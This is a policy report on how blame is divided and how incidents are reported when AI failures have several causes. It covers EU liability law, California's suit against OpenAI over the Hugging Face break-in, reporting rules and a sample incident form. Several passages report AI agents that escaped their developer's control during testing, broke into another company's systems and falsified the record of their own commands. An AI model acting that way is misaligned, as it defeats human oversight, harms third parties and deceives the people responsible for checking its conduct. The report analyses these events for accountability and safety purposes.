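| A third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a company's liability | The pharmacist's lapse doesn't reduce what either company owes the family |

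A second presumption could matter most for trained models. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can rebut the presumption. The family wouldn't have to explain why a neural network proposed a certain dose, which even its developer might be unable to do.

Company A's liability depends on where the wrong unit came from. If its own software attached the unit, that software may be a defective product. If someone typed the wrong unit and Company A only passed it on, the company supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. A data feed that a product needs in order to work can count as a component, but only if the product's manufacturer controls or authorizes the connection.

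Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for harm the product causes. A small software firm and the integrator can agree that the integrator won't seek to recover its losses from the firm, but no contract can limit what either owes the injured person.

The main gap is Hospital D's liability. The hospital used the product but didn't make it, so the family would have to sue it under national law and usually prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

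As a result, a family in the EU will often have an easier case against the companies that made an AI product than against the hospital that used it carelessly. Lawyers will concentrate on that claim. If the companies can't recover a share from the hospital afterward, the hospital may pay less than its part in the failure justifies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also sue without asking a court to divide a loss. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He didn't name the other organizations whose faults the break-in exposed, such as JFrog.

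The state's account of the cause puts OpenAI's decisions first. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports these allegations:

- OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted safeguards when it trained and tested its models.
- It tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- It ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped.
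- A culture that put growth ahead of safety lay behind these choices.

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable." This wording preempts any claim that the agents' behavior broke the causal chain between OpenAI's decisions and the harm. AB 316 may also prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. However, the law refers to harm to the plaintiff, and a court would have to decide whether that includes the state.

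These are allegations, and OpenAI has disputed the suit. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' problems may show that the behavior is hard to prevent, but they also make it easier to foresee, which helps the state's case.

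The state relies on two legal claims, neither of which requires it to trace the break-in to a single lapse. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An attorney general can seek penalties under this law without proving that anyone lost money.

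The second claim is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the public shares. OpenAI could be liable for contributing to a nuisance even if flaws in other companies' software also played a part.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents and two defendants would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if each misleading statement counted separately, but the court orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

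The suit could also produce evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope of METR's inquiry. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered the office's earlier subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over the rest.

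## What AI incident reporting rules ask about shared causes

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, according to the count in California's case. Reporting laws are meant to inform regulators of such incidents without a lawsuit. These laws also affect what regulators learn about causes, because the first report usually comes from one company, within days and before anyone has investigated properly.

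The table covers the main schemes. Only the last is purely voluntary. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets it out for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, as a model that governments can adapt.

| Scheme and current text | Who reports | Link between the AI and the harm | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (2024, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | "Provider" of a high-risk system | "Directly or indirectly" led to serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days |
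| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (July 2025) | Developers that signed it | Model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Varies by type of incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended in 2026, takes effect in January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Same definition as California's | 72 hours |
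| US road safety order (April 2025, in force since June 2025) | Makers and operators of automated vehicles, and makers of their software | Vehicle hit something, or contributed or allegedly contributed to a crash | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes |
| OECD framework (2025) | Anyone | Several options, including "contributing factor" | None |

### What counts as causing harm

Under *Article 73* (2024) of the EU's AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of such a link. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The link can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

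As usual, the test works poorly when faults overlap. In the hospital example, the model's wrong dose passes the test, but the hidden warning doesn't. A company that looks only at its own fault, and not at the product's wrong answer, could conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

The draft also excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users." The provider is the first to judge which errors were unexpected, and it has an obvious incentive to put its customers' mistakes in that category. Given what is known about automation complacency, a user's failure to read a screen should seldom count as unexpected.

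The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sets a much lower threshold. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a vehicle is involved in a crash if it hits something, or if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's collision. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and a car behind it swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi's operator has to report the crash even if it blames the other driver. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, so a company can't wait until it has verified the facts. But the order applies only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

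California's law uses more than one kind of causal link. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, defined as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer can't avoid the second definition just by showing that another organization was also at fault.

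California counts some events as incidents before anyone is harmed, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, an earlier version of its RAISE Act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

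### Which failures fall outside the rules

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, the article will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The bank still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

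Even after those dates, Article 73 wouldn't cover events like the Patriot shootdowns, the Tempe crash, the 737 MAX crashes or the Minab strike, because the AI Act exempts military systems and leaves cars and aircraft to separate safety laws.

The hospital example would probably fall outside most of Article 73 too, because software that proposes drug doses is likely to be a medical device. For such products, the article requires reports only of violations of fundamental rights. The overdose would instead come under the EU's medical device rules. These cover a hidden warning more clearly than Article 73 does, because their definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer.

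Reporting rules differ in how they would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report within five days. In California, losing control of the agents wouldn't on its own have required a report, because the break-in injured nobody.

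California's clause on deception might have applied, because some agents had falsified the record of their commands. But the clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI could argue that its test was one of these, or that the deception did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal's customer had no duty to report under this law, which covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

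Leaving out the other organizations can mean missing failures that are obvious to a customer but that the developer may never notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

The AI Act deals with this better than California's law does. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including investigation, so a hospital could have to investigate software whose code it has never seen.

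The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops its own AI system and also for one that has a system developed and sells it under its own name. If Article 73 did cover the hospital example, the provider would probably be Company C, the integrator. Company B, whose model accepted the wrong weight, might have no duty to report under that article.

### Where a report can mention someone else's fault

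The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one free-text box for what went wrong with the system, the effects and the likely causality. Final reports have another box for the provider's evaluation of root causes. A provider could list several causes there, including ones that originated at another company, but the form has no separate place to name that company or describe its role.

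The form states that filing it is not a conclusion that the AI system "caused or contributed to" the incident, which may encourage companies to report doubtful cases. A provider can also use the form to close a case as "non-reportable" if it gives a reason. Together with the exclusion for unexpected errors, this allows a provider to end its part of the process by blaming the user.

The draft guidance protects some evidence for anyone who disagrees. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Such changes could include overwriting training data or modifying log files.

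The code of practice requires signatories to give more detail about causes, including the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis. The first report can omit that analysis, but the signatory must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a matching reporting template on November 4, 2025.

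The code's root cause analysis covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, such as inputs and failed safeguards. This includes Company A's wrong unit. The hidden warning and the unread screen came after the output, so they would fit only in the more general chain of events.

California's law specifies four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The cause isn't on the list, though a developer could explain it in the description. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't compare a developer's account with anyone else's.

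The OECD's form is the best of these for shared causes. Seven of its 29 fields are mandatory, and one of those covers how the AI system was related to the incident. The person reporting can choose several answers. Direct cause and contributing factor are separate options, and others cover inaction, human error, breaches of the law, overreliance on the system or deliberate misuse of it, and anything else.

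For the hospital example, someone could select "contributing factor," "overreliance and intentional misuse" and "human error," but the form has no way to link each answer to an organization. The developer and deployer share one optional text field, and there is no field for a data supplier.

The categories cause other problems. The only field about data covers training data, but the child's weight and the outdated entry for the Minab school were faults in data that reached systems already in use. Overreliance and intentional misuse share one option, although a pharmacist who trusts a machine too much needs a different remedy from someone who abuses it. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that some countries may need additional guidelines on causes.

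### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was designed to move out of traffic after one. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

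NHTSA's order at the time gave Cruise one day to report the crash and ten days to update the report. Cruise's first reports described the collision, which another driver had started, but left out the dragging, for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible.

A law firm that Cruise hired to examine its response reported in January 2024 that the company's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the initial collision. A human driver had caused that collision, but the leaders' focus on correcting the stories seems to have distracted them from disclosing Cruise's own fault.

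| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's utilities commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The prosecutors' fine was part of an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. California's vehicle department had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, which probably hurt the company far more.

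A better question about causes might not have helped, because Cruise's employees knew about the dragging and could have described it in the narrative. The regulator's main protection against such an omission is a second source. But the only other driver involved had fled, and NHTSA's order doesn't require private motorists to report.

### Whether anyone joins the reports

Before 2025, NHTSA often received several reports of one crash, for example from the company that developed the driving software and the company that operated the car. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. If companies file separately, NHTSA encourages them to cite the other report's number so its staff can match the two.

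NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that duplicate reports had provided "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion when it wasn't clear that two reports described the same crash. The agency also extended the deadline from one day to five, because its follow-up often didn't begin for several days. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319, although some of the reduction comes from better estimates and more practice.

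The change removes some independent accounts, as well as duplicates that repeat one company's story and are of little use. If the Tempe crash happened under the current order, a report from Uber could be enough. Volvo would have to file its own only if it had materially different information, such as that Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking. But Volvo might not have seen Uber's report, so it might not know whether its own information was different.

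Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, although the agency doesn't have to agree. Most of the other fields companies must keep up to date record facts such as damage, injuries and whether the automated system was on, so the narrative is the natural place to explain a cause. The public may therefore learn that a crash happened without learning the company's explanation.

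The European rules do less to connect reports. Each form has space for a reference number from the national authority and for any other laws under which the incident was reported. But the draft guidance has no procedure for matching a provider's report with a deployer's, and its passage on the Commission's role is one line about an alert system. The code of practice lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report, but this doesn't help connect different companies' reports of the same incident.

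### How two databases recorded Patriot and Minab

Public databases collect accounts from many sources, so they can include organizations that never filed a report. They also have looser standards of causation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor requires that AI led directly or indirectly to harm, but it separately lists events where AI could plausibly have done so as hazards.

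The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for each of the two Patriot shootdowns, with several news articles attached to each. One article, The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), is attached to both. The entries' titles are less reliable than the articles. The Tornado title attributes the missile to the US Air Force, although the battery belonged to the US Army. According to the F/A-18 title, the pilot died "upon approval to fire," but in Hawley's account an officer had only ordered the launchers to get ready.

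The attached articles include causes that their titles omit, so a reader who downloaded only the titles would miss them. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) mentions the crew's inexperience and missing communications as well as the failed IFF. The Register quotes Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, who inferred from the RAF's summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, investigators had no recording to confirm that the battery had queried the Tornado properly.

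The database's basic record has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties harmed, but none for causes. Causes are recorded in optional classification schemes. One of these, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, allows for both known and potential causes, so it can represent some uncertainty, but it focuses on technical failures. None of the schemes has been applied to the whole database.

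The OECD's monitor seems to have at least two entries on Minab. One cites Maven's recommendations as a contributor to the strike. The other, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, describes the first day of airstrikes and mentions the school as one result. It names the US military and Palantir, but not Anthropic or the agency responsible for the target database.

That second entry has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task, but none for the cause. Its explanation, which an AI model generated from a news article, is that Maven "directly contributed" to the strike and was central to the incident. The explanation omits the outdated target entry, although there is much stronger evidence that it contributed. The AI Incident Database's wording, "reportedly implicated", is vaguer but fits the evidence better.

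The monitor carries a notice that its information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. A researcher who counts its entries could still record Minab as two failures of Maven.

### How much the records contain about causes

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and found only six compatible fields. Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that both databases lacked the structured fields needed for a thorough analysis of causes.

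The most detailed figures come from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of sources for incidents involving AI agents disclosed since 2022 and found 602 candidates. Of these, 115 were duplicates, or nearly one in five, which left 487 records. Each record has exactly one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Records | Records with actual harm |
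|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only prompted the behavior in a test | 2 | 0 |

The third role best fits the hospital example, because a pharmacist approved the model's dose. That role's high rate of harm doesn't prove that such cases are more dangerous, since the registry includes many demonstrations by security researchers, which rarely hurt anyone and mostly involve agents taking actions.

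Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as combinations of a model's behavior with its permissions, tools and data. Their registry allows several security categories per record but only one causal role, so they had to choose when a person and a machine both contributed. They marked that choice as debatable in 113 records, or 23 percent. Calculated from their totals, the share was 17 percent where they decided the agent had acted and 45 percent across the other three groups. The label is therefore less dependable where something other than the agent's own action seemed to matter most.

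The registry also has a field for whether safeguards worked, but Kumar and colleagues left it out of their statistics because too few sources included this information. They also could not measure how consistently people assign causes, because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

Better fields would still leave some of these gaps. Ezell and colleagues give the example of instructions to the people who rate a model's answers during training, which can bias the model. News articles are unlikely to mention these instructions, and the developer that wrote them has little incentive to publish them.

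## Writing an incident report when the causes are shared

None of the official forms links each fault to the organization behind it, so organizations that want a record of shared causes have to design their own report, preferably before an incident. Several of the design choices have good arguments on both sides.

### One report or several

A joint report gives readers a single timeline and makes the organizations resolve contradictions before they publish. But it is slow, and organizations that must agree on every sentence may leave out one another's faults. Separate reports are faster and keep disagreements visible, though each tends to cover only what its author could see. After the Hugging Face break-in, readers had to combine Hugging Face's reconstruction with the two reports described in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one by OpenAI and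 one by METR and Redwood Research.

A reasonable compromise is for the organizations to maintain one timeline and one table of faults under a shared incident number, and to let each attach its opinions in a separate account. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes that the body receiving a first report give it a number, which the reporter cites in every update. If everyone involved used the same number, a regulator could also match a hospital's report with a developer's.

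### An early report or a complete one

An early report lets other people protect themselves. Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, neither it nor OpenAI had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A customer checking its own logs for intruders needed that date much more than an explanation. Early explanations can be wrong, and people remember them anyway, as may have happened when Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defenses for the loss of three F-15Es.

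Aviation investigators report in stages. Under ICAO's Annex 13, they normally send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish the final one within a year. An AI incident report could follow the same pattern, with a first version that contains the timeline but leaves the causes blank. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, which makes it easier to publish early without claiming too much.

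The timeline needs separate entries for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the affected people heard about it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A form with a single "incident date" would omit the delay that the police complained about.

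### Rankings and percentages

A ranking helps readers decide what to fix first and makes it harder for an organization's faults to go unnoticed in a long list. But readers can easily mistake the last failure for the most important one, as in the Tempe case. An unranked list like the RAF board's can hide differences in the strength of the evidence. A report can avoid both problems by listing faults in chronological order and giving the result of a causal test and a level of confidence for each. Readers can then rank the faults for their own purposes.

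Reporting guidance sometimes makes it hard to avoid ranking the causes. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that the guidance separates these from incidents in which an attacker directed the agent. If an attacker's hidden instructions worked only because the operator had given the agent far too many permissions, whoever files the report has to decide which cause was primary.

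A safety report is better without percentages of blame. Courts and insurers eventually need them, and an investigator who knows the evidence might produce better ones than a jury. But neither Shapley shares nor mock jurors' percentages have proved dependable, and a percentage would be the first thing a lawyer quoted from the report.

### The form, filled in

The form below shows how the report might look in the hospital example. The dates, evidence and objections are invented, like the rest of the case. The report is numbered 2026-0311 and marked "final."

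| Time | Event | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 9:02 a.m. | Company A's system sends the child's weight as 33 kilograms | Matching copies at Companies A and C | Known |
| 9:02 | Company B's model proposes 330 milligrams, with a low-confidence warning | Company B's output log | Known |
| 9:03 | Company C's interface displays the dose but not the warning | Working copy of the old interface | Estimated |
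| 9:04 | The pharmacist approves the dose | Hospital D's approval record | Known |
| About 9:30 | A nurse gives the drug | Nurse's note | Estimated |
| 2:15 p.m. | A doctor notices the overdose | Patient's chart | Known |
| March 5 | Hospital D informs the three companies | Emails | Known |

The second part has one row for each fault.

| Fault and organization | Evidence | Would correcting it have prevented the overdose? | Confidence | Fix, owner and deadline | Dissent |
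|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sent with the wrong unit (Company A) | The child's record has 33 pounds, but the message has 33 kilograms | Yes | High | Convert and check units before sending; Company A, April 1 | None |
| Implausible weight accepted (Company B) | The same model version accepted the weight in all 50 repeat runs | Yes | High | Reject weights that are implausible for the patient's age; Company B, April 15 | Company B says its contract made Company C responsible for checking inputs |
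| Warning hidden (Company C) | The old interface hides low-confidence warnings | Not alone, but yes if the pharmacist had also read warnings | High that it was hidden, medium on its effect | Block approval until the pharmacist answers the warning; Company C, May 1 | Company C says this pharmacist ignored warnings anyway |
| Warnings unread (Hospital D) | When an earlier version displayed warnings, the pharmacist approved 19 of 20 flagged doses within three seconds | Not alone, but yes if the interface had also displayed the warning | Medium | Limit approvals per hour and review the fastest ones; Hospital D, April 15 | Hospital D says nobody could have read a hidden warning |

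The confidence column separates confidence that a fault occurred from confidence that it affected the outcome, which investigators often conflate. For example, they can be almost certain that the interface hid the warning but unsure whether this pharmacist would have read it.

The last column also makes the excuses easier to judge by putting Company C's beside Hospital D's. Company B's objection is about who had the duty to check the weight. A causal test can't settle that, so the form should record the objection and leave the question to the contract or a court. The organization should be able to add its dissent but not delete the finding, much as countries can append comments to an air accident report.

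A small deployer can't investigate a model it doesn't control. In the first version of this report, Hospital D could have completed only its own row. For Company B's row, it should enter "unknown" and say who has the evidence and when the hospital asked for it. Regulators and other customers could then see if a request had gone unanswered. A contract can also require the developer to preserve its logs and rerun the model within a set number of days. Hospital D probably has no contract with Company B, so it would need Company C to pass that requirement on to Company B.

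### What a single "root cause" field would lose

If the form had one field for the root cause, the answer would depend on who filled it in. Hospital D would probably write that the pharmacist failed to check the dose. It would then likely retrain the pharmacist, which would leave the warning hidden.

Company C could truthfully write that Company A sent the wrong unit. Correcting the unit would have prevented this overdose. But if a nurse later mistyped another child's weight, the model could still accept it and the interface would still hide the warning.

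The last check failed for two reasons and needs two repairs. Using the but-for test to choose a single cause would leave both reasons out of the report.

### What hospitals do with their findings

Many hospitals investigate serious errors through root cause analysis, which usually looks for several causes despite its name. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 studies of such work, covering 2,818 investigations at 171 hospitals. They extracted 4,579 recommendations from ten of the studies and graded them on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The scale favors changes that don't depend on people remembering to behave differently. Of the recommendations, 3,262 fitted the scale:

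| Strength | Share | Most common type | Equivalent in the dosing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.8% | Standardizing equipment or a process | The model can't accept an implausible weight |
| Medium | 28.2% | Improving a policy or guideline | A checklist for children's doses |
| Weak | 65.0% | Training | Retraining the pharmacist |

Only 16 recommendations were for engineering controls that force people to act safely. Another 656 were too vague to classify, including 280 that were simply to provide counseling. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, which is closer to the dosing example, also found that most proposals were weak or vague.

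A warning is also a weak measure on this scale, so Company C's most obvious repair, displaying the warning again, would be little better than retraining. Blocking approval until the pharmacist responds is stronger, though a pharmacist in a hurry may learn to click through that too.

Only 10 of the 4,579 recommendations involved an outside organization. Lea and colleagues suggest that internal investigators may concentrate on what they think they can change. In the dosing example, three of the four repairs belong to other companies, so a hospital that followed this pattern would miss most of the repairs. The form's "owner" entry is meant to prevent that by requiring a name for every repair, including those the hospital can only request.

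Strong recommendations may not always work better than weak ones. The scale for rating their strength has little empirical support, and none of the 11 studies fully reported whether similar incidents happened again. In one study, local managers rated 84 percent of 277 completed actions as having made things "better" or "much better," but they were judging their own hospitals' actions. Another found that similar incidents recurred despite repeated investigations. Hospitals have commonly used root cause analysis for decades, but there is still very little evidence about how much harm it prevents.

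### Confidential or public

The best-known argument for confidential reporting comes from a plane crash. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

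In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration began paying NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run a confidential reporting system. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Analysts remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. They have also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the system's early days to 8,841 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. That growth suggests that aviation workers trust the system, although air traffic has also grown and filing has become easier.

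Pilots also have a personal reason to report. If they file a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the aviation agency generally won't fine them or suspend their licenses, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't use it. This is a good compromise because it encourages people to report close calls without excusing the worst conduct.

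The system has limits as a model for AI. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency doesn't verify the reports, so they can reveal a hazard but can't establish what caused an accident. They also come from individuals rather than businesses. A pilot mainly worries about losing a license, which the aviation agency can agree not to take away, but a company may worry most about being sued by the people it harmed, and no regulator can waive that without new legislation. Anonymity is also harder to provide when there are only about five leading US developers, because readers would almost certainly be able to identify the company from a report about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

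A confidential channel could still help the people who work with AI systems. Hospital D's pharmacist might have noticed that warnings had stopped, and an engineer at Company B might have known that the model accepted odd weights. If both could report to the same neutral body, its analysts could connect two facts that neither employer had connected.

Company reports raise a harder problem because they can incriminate the company that writes them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may respond by reporting less. In July 2026, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Other developers' silence is weak evidence that they had no such failures.

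IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme and imposing legal sanctions on those that misreport. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls for liability for severe harms with no "blanket safe harbor." A law could reconcile these positions by keeping the report's analysis and opinions out of a damages suit while leaving the logs, messages and design documents available as evidence. American courts make a similar distinction between the NTSB's findings and its factual records. The child's family could still prove its case, and Company B would lose less by explaining its mistake honestly.

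Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping the whole report confidential. The completed form contains no code, training data or model parameters. Company B reveals only that its model accepted an implausible weight, which other hospitals using the model urgently need to know. Technical details can go in a confidential annex for investigators. The public version should state what kind of information was withheld, so that nobody mistakes a redaction for a finding that nothing went wrong.

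### Who leads?

The four organizations in the hospital example could name a neutral coordinator in their contracts, such as an engineer none of them employs. The coordinator would collect the evidence, complete the table and have the final say on its wording, subject to the dissents. But a coordinator can't force anyone to hand over records, and a contract doesn't bind a company that didn't sign it.

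Aviation shows the value of an investigator with authority to examine every organization involved. In January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk and an American Airlines flight collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026) led a single investigation that covered the Army, the airline and air traffic control, and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The NTSB couldn't order anyone to act on them, and by March 2026 Congress was considering a bill that would require the transportation and defense departments to act.

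Nobody had that role after the Hugging Face break-in, so several people and groups asked questions separately. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management was investigating. Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had requested, and thought its answers revealed serious errors at OpenAI and in third-party software. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reported that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders had asked the administration for an independent investigation.

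The break-in also led to proposals for something more permanent:

- GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training and testing. It would also specify which data developers must preserve, test legal protections for early and candid reports, and check that developers carry out their repairs.
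- Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).
- A bipartisan bill in Congress would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.
- A policy framework for Utah asks companies in the state's AI testing program to pledge to publish investigation findings, as the NTSB does, according to StateScoop.

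The White House's AI task force has asked a Pentagon official to design a process for developers to report incidents to the government. The October guidance also calls for developers to analyze root causes and write after-action reports, but it is voluntary, and the company whose system failed does the analysis.

The new body's powers matter much more than its name. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022, could not subpoena evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI board with the same weaknesses might not get evidence from an uncooperative company, and the government could dismiss its members at any time. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that the board should also be able to choose its own questions and run the model involved.

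Follow-up would help address the objection that shared causes dilute accountability. When four organizations are at fault, each may wait for the others to act. Giving every repair a named owner and a deadline makes waiting harder, especially if someone publishes the missed deadlines. The NTSB similarly publishes grades for the responses to its recommendations, and GovAI's brief recommends similar scrutiny of developers' repairs.

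When causes are shared, the main weakness of GovAI's proposal is its focus on the most advanced developers. In the dosing example, it might cover only Company B, or none of the four organizations if the model was small. An investigator with authority only over developers could fully explain why the model accepted the weight, but could only ask Company A, Company C and Hospital D for everything else.
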